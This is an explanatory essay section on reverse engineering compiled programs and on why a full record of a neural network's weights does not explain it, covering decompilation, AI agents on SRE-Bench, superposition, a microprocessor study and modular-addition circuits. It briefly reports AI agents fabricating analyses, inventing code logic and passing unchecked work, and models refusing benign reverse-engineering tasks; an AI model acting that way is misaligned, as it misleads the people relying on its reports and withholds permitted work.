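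## How hard is it to reverse engineer software without its source code?

The tools that recovered models and chats from memory relied on frameworks whose source code is public. Most commercial software and almost all malware come without source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) cites a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 46.5% of which come from vendors that don't release their source code. To understand a program without its source code, an analyst has to start from the file the processor runs.

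### What compilation discards

Programmers write source code in a language such as C. A compiler translates it into machine code, which is the instructions a processor carries out, encoded as numbers. The compiler drops the comments and most of the names and types, because the processor doesn't need them to run the program. Machine code may show that a value is four bytes long, but not that it is a price or a date.

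Compilers also rearrange programs to make them faster. They may copy a short function into every place that uses it, delete code that has no effect, and change the order of the rest. *FidelityGPT* (2025) therefore lists structural elements of the source code among the things lost in compilation, along with variable names and comments.

Compilation preserves everything that affects the program's behaviour, including the constants, the text it displays and its requests to the operating system. The names of functions in shared libraries usually remain too, because the operating system needs them to connect the program to those libraries. A compiler can also leave the programmer's own function names in the file, but publishers often remove them before release.

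Analysts use two main tools to read a compiled program. A disassembler writes out each machine instruction in a readable notation called assembly. A decompiler produces an approximation of the original source code, which is easier to read than assembly but involves some guesswork.

### A late fee in 26 bytes

Suppose a library's lending software contains this invented function:

```c
/* Late fee in cents. Members get three days' grace. */
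int late_fee(struct loan *l)
{
    int days = l->days_late;
    if (l->is_member)
        days = days - GRACE_DAYS;
    if (days <= 0)
        return 0;
    return days * DAILY_FEE;
}
```

Elsewhere, the programmer has set GRACE_DAYS to 3 and DAILY_FEE to 25. The loan record starts with two four-byte numbers for the book and the borrower, so days_late begins at byte 8 and is_member at byte 12. For a common Intel or AMD processor, a compiler could turn the function into 26 bytes:

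| Bytes | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8B 47 08 | mov eax, [rdi+8] | Load the number 8 bytes past the input address |
| 83 7F 0C 00 | cmp dword [rdi+12], 0 | Compare the number 12 bytes past it with 0 |
| 74 03 | je +3 | If they are equal, skip the next instruction |
| 83 E8 03 | sub eax, 3 | Subtract 3 |
| 85 C0 | test eax, eax | Check the sign of the result |
| 7E 07 | jle +7 | If it is 0 or less, jump to the "xor" line |
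| 8D 04 80 | lea eax, [rax+rax*4] | Multiply by 5 |
| 8D 04 80 | lea eax, [rax+rax*4] | Multiply by 5 again |
| C3 | ret | Return the result |
| 31 C0 | xor eax, eax | Set the result to 0 |
| C3 | ret | Return it |

The number 25 has vanished, because two of these quick multiplications by 5 usually take less time than one ordinary multiplication by 25. A decompiler such as Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, can put it back. Its output would look roughly like this:

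```c
int FUN_00401130(long param_1)
{
  int iVar1;

  iVar1 = *(int *)(param_1 + 8);
  if (*(int *)(param_1 + 0xc) != 0) {
    iVar1 = iVar1 + -3;
  }
  if (iVar1 < 1) {
    return 0;
  }
  return iVar1 * 0x19;
}
```

In hexadecimal, 0xc is 12 and 0x19 is 25. The decompiler generated the names "param_1" and "iVar1". "param_1" is a pointer to a loan record, but the decompiler shows it as a plain number because this function alone isn't enough to determine what is at that address.

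An analyst who reads this output can predict the function's result for any input, but still doesn't know what the function is for. The same 26 bytes could calculate damage in a game, where a shield takes 3 off the strength of a blow and the player loses 25 units of health for each remaining point. The analyst has to look at the rest of the program to find out the function's purpose. If another function calls this one and displays the result after the words "Late fee", the analyst can work out what the fields mean and rename them.

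### How experts proceed

Real programs have thousands of such functions, so analysts have to choose which ones to read. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to retrace a recent piece of work while sharing their screens. Some looked for security flaws and others analysed malware, but they worked in much the same way.

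The analysts began with an overview of the program. Fifteen of the 16 listed the text it contained and the system functions it used, and seven ran it to see what it did. One saw a message that the free version had limited features. There was nowhere to enter a licence code, so this analyst guessed that the program checked the licence over the internet. The analyst then searched the disassembled code for the message, because the check was probably near it.

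Next, the analysts scanned the promising parts for familiar patterns, which the researchers call beacons. In one piece of malware, an analyst noticed the addresses of several well-known websites, followed by attempts to connect to each. Having seen this before, the analyst concluded that the malware was testing for an internet connection. Another analyst, reading a function line by line, saw a count from 0 to 51 and thought of a deck of cards.

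Scanning gave the experts specific guesses, which they mostly tested by running the program. Thirteen ran it under chosen conditions, and 12 used a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory. One expert suspected that some malware used a public encryption method called Blowfish, so they ran the malware and a public version of Blowfish on the same file of zeros to compare the results. Five experts changed the program to force it down a particular path. The results led to new guesses, and the experts went back to scanning.

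These tests nearly meet the definition of understanding as an account that predicts behaviour in new conditions and after changes. The accounts were also short, because the experts ignored most of the code. Votipka and colleagues saw no one read more than 50 lines one by one.

Reverse engineering is slow even for experts. Participants in one study had spent between several hours and several weeks on the programs they demonstrated. *RE-mind* (2022) recorded 72 people, 33 of them experts, as they analysed two unfamiliar programs. They spent 16,325 minutes in total, an average of almost four hours each.

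### Two years for one game

Video game fans have documented some of the most thorough reverse engineering projects. In a "matching" decompilation, they write new source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original, using the same compiler and settings. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes a description of this process by Chris Lewis, who was decompiling the 1999 Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2.

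Lewis started in September 2024 and finished a little under two years later. Lewis writes in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that AI coding agents quickly raised the share of matching code from about 25% to 58%. Progress then slowed, and at about 75% it stopped, "perhaps for good". In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis reports that newer models and other hobbyists got the project past that point. Lewis considers the hobbyists more important than any model, because they answered questions, explained the tools and decompiled some of the hardest functions themselves.

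The team that decompiled the Nintendo 64 game The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time had a different kind of help. It worked mainly from a later GameCube version that still contained some of the developers' debugging commands, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled*.

### What AI agents have changed

By October 2026, AI had made this work so much easier that decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced that it was closing (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra sped up the work significantly when people guided them and reviewed their code. Others were taking over unfinished projects and completing them with AI, which the administrator said had broken the community.

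Controlled tests also show a large change. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. The researchers scored each written analysis on seven points, such as whether it identified the encryption method. Three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, did about as well as the ten best people on each program. These models took about 11 minutes per program, while those people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

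The researchers also had the decompiler return the original source code instead of its own output. This raised the average score of all nine models by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other, but the leading commercial models did not improve significantly. So on small programs, missing names and types may no longer hold back the best models much. More worryingly, weak models sometimes made up their analysis after barely looking at the program, as happened in 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero.

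Spence and colleagues built a harder test, SRE-Bench. It uses 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch and never published, so no model could have seen them in training. The programs average about 16,900 lines of source code and include compressors, games and harmless imitations of malware. The researchers produced 262 versions by changing the compiler settings and adding protections against analysis. Each version has six automatically marked tasks. With a compressor, for example, the agent has to work out an undocumented file format well enough to unpack archives exactly.

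| Model | Versions with all six tasks solved | Average cost per version | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 of 181 (82.3%) | $13.50 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 of 254 (31.5%) | $42.50 | 88 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 of 223 (26.9%) | $34.70 | 123 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 256 (12.5%) | $23.60 | 81 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 262 (3.8%) | $17.80 | 46 minutes |

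The totals differ mainly because some models refused tasks that looked like hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused so often that only 181 of its runs counted. In a separate test without safeguards or budget limits, it solved 88.0% of versions on a single attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. The second figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because an analyst without the answers would still have to work out which attempt was right.

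A program's size and familiarity both affect the cost of reverse engineering it. The researchers compared three compressors, with eight versions of each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every version of a new program of about 1,100 lines, at $0.90 each, and every version of a well-known public compressor with about 200 changed lines, at $2.19 each. It solved seven of the eight versions of the full-sized private compressor, at $31.45 each.

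Many commercial programs are far larger than anything in SRE-Bench. Doria and colleagues found that successful agents read widely through a program and seldom reread code, which works only if the model can fit most of the code in its context. They decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group of programs, were too long for a model that can take in a million tokens at once.

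AI also helps people who do the analysis themselves, especially novices. *Decompiling the Synergy*, which supplied the human results for Doria and colleagues, found that novices with an AI assistant understood programs about 98% faster and caught up with experts, who gained little from the assistant.

### Readable code, matching code and understood code

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how AI agents can appear to succeed when they haven't. Heumann and other hobbyists had several agents decompile a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware identifies it as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. After a month, the agents had worked through about 80% of the game. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the new code was very easy to read.

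Much of that code was wrong. The agents had mixed up the layouts of data structures, invented some logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. Another agent was supposed to catch such errors, but it tended to accept whatever justification the first agents gave in their comments. Heumann concluded that the project needed an automatic check of each function against the original. According to Tom's Hardware, 83% of the functions eventually matched the original byte for byte.

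Ordinary tests can miss errors like these. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) examines a function that converts a position number into coordinates on a grid. The grid consists of bands six columns wide, except for the last band, which can be narrower. One AI decompiler's version used a single variable for both widths, so it wrongly used the narrower width to calculate where the last band starts. For position 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the original function gives (12, 6), but the decompiled version gives (8, −2).

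The new version still passed all ten tests that came with the function, because none of them reached the last band. Liu and colleagues generated 100 more varied inputs, and the new version gave the right answer on only 70.

They found the same pattern across several hundred functions. When the strongest language model in one part of their tests rewrote Ghidra's output, the share of functions that compiled rose from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. After some systems rewrote the code, as many as a tenth of functions with a known security flaw no longer crashed when they should have, so an analyst looking for the flaw in the new code would have missed it. Ghidra marks what it can't work out with obvious placeholders, whereas a language model may fill the gap with something plausible. However, these systems are weaker than the best agents, and one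 of them, GLM-5.2, came last on SRE-Bench.

A byte-for-byte match rules out such errors. If a rebuilt game is identical to the original file, it will behave identically on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. But a match doesn't show what the code is for. The late-fee function and the game's damage function compile to the same 26 bytes, so source code for either would match. Someone could also produce a match while leaving every variable with a name like "iVar1".

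The finished *Super Mario 64* project has source code that rebuilds five releases of the game, but its contributors say they are still naming and documenting the code. Lewis likewise warns that a 100% match doesn't mean the code is perfectly understood, since many functions in *Snowboard Kids 2* still have automatically generated names.

Understanding a program doesn't require a match either. To get the last details right, Lewis had to add instructions that force the compiler to put certain values in particular places. The game would generally work the same way without these instructions, so they don't help explain it. The participants in Votipka and colleagues' study learned what they needed to know about their programs without rebuilding them.

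### What theory rules out

Mathematicians have proved that some general methods of analyzing programs can't exist. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties that depend only on a program's output for each input, not on how the code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

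The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. If someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program outputs 0 for every input, they could use it to find out whether a program M finishes on an input x. They would write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on x, and then outputs 0. This program outputs 0 for every input if M finishes on x, and outputs nothing if M doesn't. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The same argument works for other properties, with a different final step in the new program.

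Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. This is not practical, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but an analyst usually has one program and can look for an argument specific to it. For example, the late-fee function never returns a negative number if days_late is between 0 and 85,899,345. It either returns 0 or multiplies a positive number by 25, and within that range the product fits in 32 bits. A general tool can also avoid this limit by sometimes returning "unknown".

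A second group of results concerns obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. A perfect obfuscator would let people efficiently work out from the obfuscated code only what they could also work out by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs.

They did it by constructing programs from which a certain secret can always be extracted. In simplified form, such a program contains two long random numbers, a and b, and has two modes. In the first mode, it takes a number and returns b if that number is a, and 0 otherwise. In the second mode, it takes another program, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

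Someone who can only run the program will almost certainly never guess a, so they can't tell it apart from a similar program whose first mode always returns 0. Someone who has the code can give the program a copy of itself in the second mode. The program then returns 1, while the similar program would return 0. This works no matter how thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because the scrambled version must still do the same thing.

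The result means that some programs can't be perfectly obfuscated, but it doesn't mean that analysts can extract every secret from every program. A login program, for instance, may store only a hash of the password. An analyst could understand every instruction in it and still have no practical way to recover the password if it is strong.

Cryptographers have since constructed a weaker form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build it from four assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, all of which cryptographers had already studied. It might hide which of two methods a program uses to sort a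 list, but someone who runs the program can still see that it sorts lists.

These theorems don't establish how hard it is to analyse a particular commercial program. Companies usually protect their software with methods that have no such mathematical guarantee, such as decrypting each piece of code only when the program needs it, or checking whether a debugger is attached. SRE-Bench includes 44 protections of this sort, and their effect depended heavily on the model doing the analysis. They reduced Claude Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 tasks out of six to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 0.10, although each task it solved cost about one and a half times as much.

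## Why does a complete record of a neural network not explain it?

Like a compiled program, a trained neural network is a long list of numbers that a machine can run but people can't easily read. The hobbyists who decompiled Snowboard Kids 2 knew that its source code had once existed. Programmers write the code that trains a network, but nobody writes the steps that the trained network carries out, so there may be no readable version of those steps to recover.

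### A program that nobody wrote

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) matches the parts of a neural network to the parts of an ordinary program. Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic and was one of the first people to try to reverse engineer neural networks systematically.

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program file | Weights |
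| Processor that runs it | Architecture (the fixed arrangement of layers and operations) |
| Memory while it runs | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer's activations. Each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has 8,192 neurons in its second step. A feature is a property that the network represents, often as a pattern across many activations, such as "this text is in French".

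The comparison gives a good reason to look inside a network instead of only testing it. Llama 3.2 has about 10^51 possible ten-token prompts, too many to try. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test, but an analyst who reads the late-fee function can predict its result for every loan, because the code is a finite description of what the program does. A network's weights are also a finite description, and could be used the same way if someone could make sense of them.

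In the late-fee function, the instruction to subtract 3 meant little until the analyst knew that the number was a count of days. Similarly, a weight determines how strongly one activation affects a later one, but its value means little unless we know what the two activations represent. Olah therefore considers finding meaningful variables the central task.

Neurons are only partly comparable to the variables in a computer program. Programmers usually store one thing in each variable, and processors are built to handle whole bytes, so an analyst can often see where one variable ends and the next begins. Training sometimes produces neurons that each represent one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah likens this to a program with a strange memory layout.

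A network also lacks the names and specifications that can confirm an analyst's guess. The phrase "Late fee" elsewhere in the program could show what the function was for, and hobbyists could prove their new code correct by compiling it and comparing the bytes. No document specifies what layer 9 of a language model is supposed to do, and if a researcher writes a program that imitates the layer, no compiler will turn it back into the same weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, borrows Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

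Olah points out that people can often understand an operating system eventually, even though it is also enormous. Programmers divided it into parts they could understand, but nothing in training requires a network to have such parts.

### Three features in two numbers

One reason a neuron may respond to several things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A small example shows how this works and why a perfect copy of the activations may not be enough to separate the features.

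Take a layer with only two activations that has to represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature has a direction, which is the pair of numbers it adds to the activations when its strength is 1:

- A adds (1, 0)
- B adds (−0.5, 0.866)
- C adds (−0.5, −0.866)

These directions are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows from the same point. A feature is easy to identify if it is the only one present. For each direction, an investigator multiplies the activations by the direction's corresponding numbers, adds the products and ignores the result if it is negative. When only A is present, the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only A remains, at the correct strength.

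The trouble begins when several features are present. If A and B have strength 1 and C is absent, the activations are

1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.866) + 0 × (−0.5, −0.866) = (0.5, 0.866)

If A and B have strength 2 and C has strength 1, they are

2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.866) + 1 × (−0.5, −0.866) = (0.5, 0.866)

The three feature directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature's strength doesn't change the activations. For example, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give exactly the same activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to show that no method can tell three equally strong features from none.

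To choose between the two answers, an investigator needs an assumption that isn't in the numbers. The usual assumption is that only a few features are present at a time, which is called sparsity. If at most two of the three features can be present and no strength is negative, (1, 1, 0) is the only possible answer. But if the true strengths were (2, 2, 1), the investigator would get the wrong answer and couldn't detect the mistake from the activations.

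A complete record also contains the input and the activations of earlier layers, which might settle the question. But an investigator could use this information only if they already knew what A, B and C stand for and how the earlier layers compute them.

Networks use superposition because it lets them represent more features than they have activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two activations and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

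Rare features can share a number with little loss of information. A network could store two features in a single number, with +1 for the first and −1 for the second. It loses both only when they occur together and cancel out. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens in one input in 10,000.

The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of activations in a layer, so the 2,048 numbers in Llama's main vector could represent far more than 2,048 features. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their results apply to real networks, because the networks they trained were so small.

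In the example with A, B and C, the investigator knew the three directions, but in a trained language model researchers have to estimate the directions as well as the strengths. Shi and colleagues treat estimating the directions as a separate problem. A set of directions can reproduce the activations accurately without being the set the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding directions, do not find a unique set.

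### A chip studied like a brain

Superposition can't be the whole explanation, because researchers can have a complete record of a system that people designed and still fail to understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers already know how this chip works, so the researchers could check whether the methods revealed it.

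Another team had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the circuits and mapped the connections between 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). The team used this map to build a simulator that outputs the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on this simulator.

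Neuroscientists often study a brain region by seeing what an animal can no longer do when that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

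No transistor in this chip is specific to any one game, though a neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor is part of a simple component, such as a circuit that adds two digits. One game may happen to need a component during its start-up that the other two don't. Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that the results would carry over to other games.

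The results are accurate, and they even include what happens when someone changes a part. But they aren't understanding as defined earlier, because they are a long list of separate facts that probably doesn't apply to a fourth game.

The other methods also found real patterns in the data:

| Method | What it found | Why this fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, including one that stores data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how it computes |
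| Comparing each transistor's activity with the picture | Some transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples was directly related to that brightness |
| Comparing transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall | The chip's simple interactions produced statistics much like a brain's |
| Averaging activity over small areas | Rhythms similar to brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
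| Testing whether activity in one area predicts later activity in another | Some real influences between components | It missed one obvious influence and reported another that doesn't exist |
| Summarising all activity as six signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | They didn't show how the chip processes information |

### What was missing

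Jonas and Kording describe the missing part with a scheme that the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio set out in 1982. It divides the explanation of any information-processing system into three levels:

- The computational level is the problem the system solves, such as adding two numbers.
- The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents the numbers. The chip writes numbers in binary, adds them digit by digit and carries a 1 when necessary.
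- The implementation level is the physical machinery, in this case transistors and wires.

The simulator provided everything at the implementation level, and anyone who has played the games has some idea of what the chip is for. The neuroscience methods failed to find the algorithmic level, and none of the analyses produced the hierarchy that an engineer would describe. In that description, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the components that carry it out. One of these components does arithmetic and contains an adder, which is made of one-digit adders. Each of those is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

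The operator of a language model is in a similar position. The weights and activations describe the model completely at the implementation level. At the computational level, the operator knows that the developer trained it to predict tokens, and often to give answers that people rate highly. But the operator has no account of the level in between, which would explain how the model gets from a question to a refusal.

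We may learn little about brains from the chip experiment, because brains are noisy, can often compensate for damage, and contain hundreds of types of neurons. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, written for a Stanford neuroscience institute, Benster points out that damage to a computer tends to crash a program, while damage to a brain more often changes behaviour slightly. Removing parts may therefore reveal more about brains than about chips. Benster also notes that Jonas and Kording left out a powerful kind of experiment, stimulating small groups of neurons and watching what happens elsewhere. On a chip, researchers could apply voltages to one transistor, then to a few at a time, and eventually to the adder.

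Jonas and Kording accept that chips and brains differ, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. They also think many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. Benster doubts that a brain can be divided into neat components the way a chip can.

Researchers can record everything in a neural network and change any part of it, as they can with the chip. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) adds that they also know the learning rule and every example the network has seen, but still have to work out what it would mean to understand the result. In a preprint of the chip study, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that the chip's components are known to be meaningful "because the designers told us so". Researchers have no such assurance about a trained network, because nobody designed its components,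 just as nobody designed those of a brain.

They also said they could have made more progress if the chip had performed a single operation over and over, or if they had known to search for an adder. Researchers who study neural networks can set up both conditions.

### A network that adds by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network only to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which becomes 37 after subtracting 113.

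The network works like a language model but has only one layer, with 512 neurons. Its dimensions imply roughly 226,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all the others right too, so it must have acquired a general method.

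The network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, which gave the researchers a clue to its method. They worked out that the network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In the simplest version, the number a is a hand on a dial that has turned through a/113 of a full circle. Turning the hand by 100/113 and then by 50/113 of a circle takes it past the top and leaves it at 37/113. This position represents 37, the right answer, because each full turn subtracts 113 from the sum.

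The network does this in three steps, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k:

1. The embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, the output weights calculate a score:

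   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But with k = 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998. The network avoids such near ties by running the procedure with five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

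The researchers tested this account by removing parts, as Jonas and Kording had done with the chip, but they had a hypothesis that predicted which removals would matter. Removing any of the five waves from the output made the network much worse, and removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula based on a single wave. When the researchers replaced those neurons with their formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the network gave as many correct answers as before.

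This meets the definition of understanding unusually well. A few lines of trigonometry summarize some 226,000 weights and predict how the network handles new pairs and what happens when someone removes part of it.

### Why this doesn't settle the case of large models

Llama 3.2 1B has more than 5,000 times as many weights as the addition network, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 12 million times as many. The addition network also had only one task, which follows an exact rule, and the researchers knew enough mathematics to recognise its method. A language model does a great many things at once, and many of them follow no exact rule. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would probably need automated methods.

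Even for addition, one explanation doesn't cover every network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later research in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same task. The paper looks for a more abstract method that all these mechanisms share.

Research on multiplication is more encouraging. When researchers looked for waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime number, they found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a much less tidy method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to researchers analyzing the networks with the wrong mathematical tool.

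The right tool relies on the fact that every positive number below the prime is a power of a single number, modulo the prime. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, as is 12. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network's activations again consisted of a few clean waves. The network was multiplying by adding exponents. A network's apparent complexity is therefore weak evidence that it has no simple explanation.

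*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most detailed analyses have covered small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers studying larger models may find one mechanism that contributes to a behaviour and miss others.

### Do short explanations exist?

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), one working assumption of mechanistic interpretability is that large networks contain procedures that people can understand.

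Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. They reason that a network that performs well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and a regularity by definition has a shorter description than the data. The addition network fits this argument, since it handled new pairs well only after it had acquired a rule. But the argument doesn't establish how much shorter the description would be, or whether a person could follow it.

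According to Amodei, researchers at Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and even a small model may contain a billion or more. Describing 30 million features in ten words each would take 300 million words, and that would not include how the features interact.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that features are themselves organised into larger patterns. Some seem to form families, such as neurons that respond to a particular word in a particular language. A researcher who understood the pattern would not need to study every member, just as someone can understand a large database without reading every entry. Many features also recur across networks, at least those that process images, so work on one model could help with the next. Olah calls these ideas extremely speculative.

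*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that a complete record would explain a network. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for the board game Go, despite long efforts to set out good play in books. Beyond the first few rules, there are always many more that affect how well someone plays.

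They expect general-purpose systems to be even harder to summarise than Go programs, because much of what these systems learn is arbitrary. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them, and that a famous song is about red ones. Nobody could work out these facts from a general principle. A network with as much knowledge as a person has to store such facts, and a complete account of the network has to include them.

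*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, similarly argues that an advanced model is too large to reduce to an explanation a person could grasp. The model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary might cover the typical cases but would lose the unusual ones, which are often the most dangerous.

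The argument from size is only partly convincing. The addition network has a very short explanation despite its 226,000 weights, so a large file doesn't prove that the explanation must be long. But the commentary is right that a short explanation would let a short program replace the network. A single line of ordinary code could replace the addition network. Nobody knows of a program nearly that short that could replace a language model.

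Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how a network learns instead. The code that trains a network may be less than 100 lines long, and people understand it well. This knowledge is valuable, but as with OPEN-1B, it doesn't explain a particular answer. The code also needs an enormous amount of data to produce the model.

The AI Frontiers commentary favours studying patterns across many neurons at once, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording are wary of comparisons with physics. A temperature can summarise the molecules in a gas because they are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be different. Olah worries that researchers who start from a general idea will easily find false support for it. For example, an early layer of a network that recognises dogs may detect only snouts and fur, but a test for "dog" would still succeed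 there because snouts and fur predict dogs so well.

Separating stored facts from the procedures that use them narrows the disagreement between the two sides. Lillicrap and Kording's case is strongest for facts, since no short account could contain every fact a language model stores about balloons. But a short account could still describe how the model looks up such a fact, and that would be enough to explain many of its answers. Olah's database would work the same way, with a simple organisation and a great many entries.

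Researchers don't yet know how much of the rest of a model's behaviour follows general procedures. A refusal might depend on a few features that an investigator could name, or on thousands of small influences that add up differently for each request. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that some trained networks can't be understood, but allow that people may one day find a compact way to describe them. Until someone does either, researchers can't conclude that refusals have no short explanation just because nobody has found one, or that they have one just because addition does.

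## How much of a model's internal state can be decoded today?

Researchers can recover much of what a language model represents while it processes or generates text, but no current method gives a complete and reliable account of even one activation vector. The methods also differ in scope. A probe tests for one property that a researcher chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder lists many candidate features, an attribution graph estimates how features affect an answer, and a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English.

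### Testing for one property

Suppose a chatbot's operator wants to know whether its activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The operator runs the model on many requests, labels each one, and records the vector h that leaves a certain layer. A probe is a simple formula that the operator fits to these examples, usually

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w, a list of weights the same length as h, and a number b until p is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

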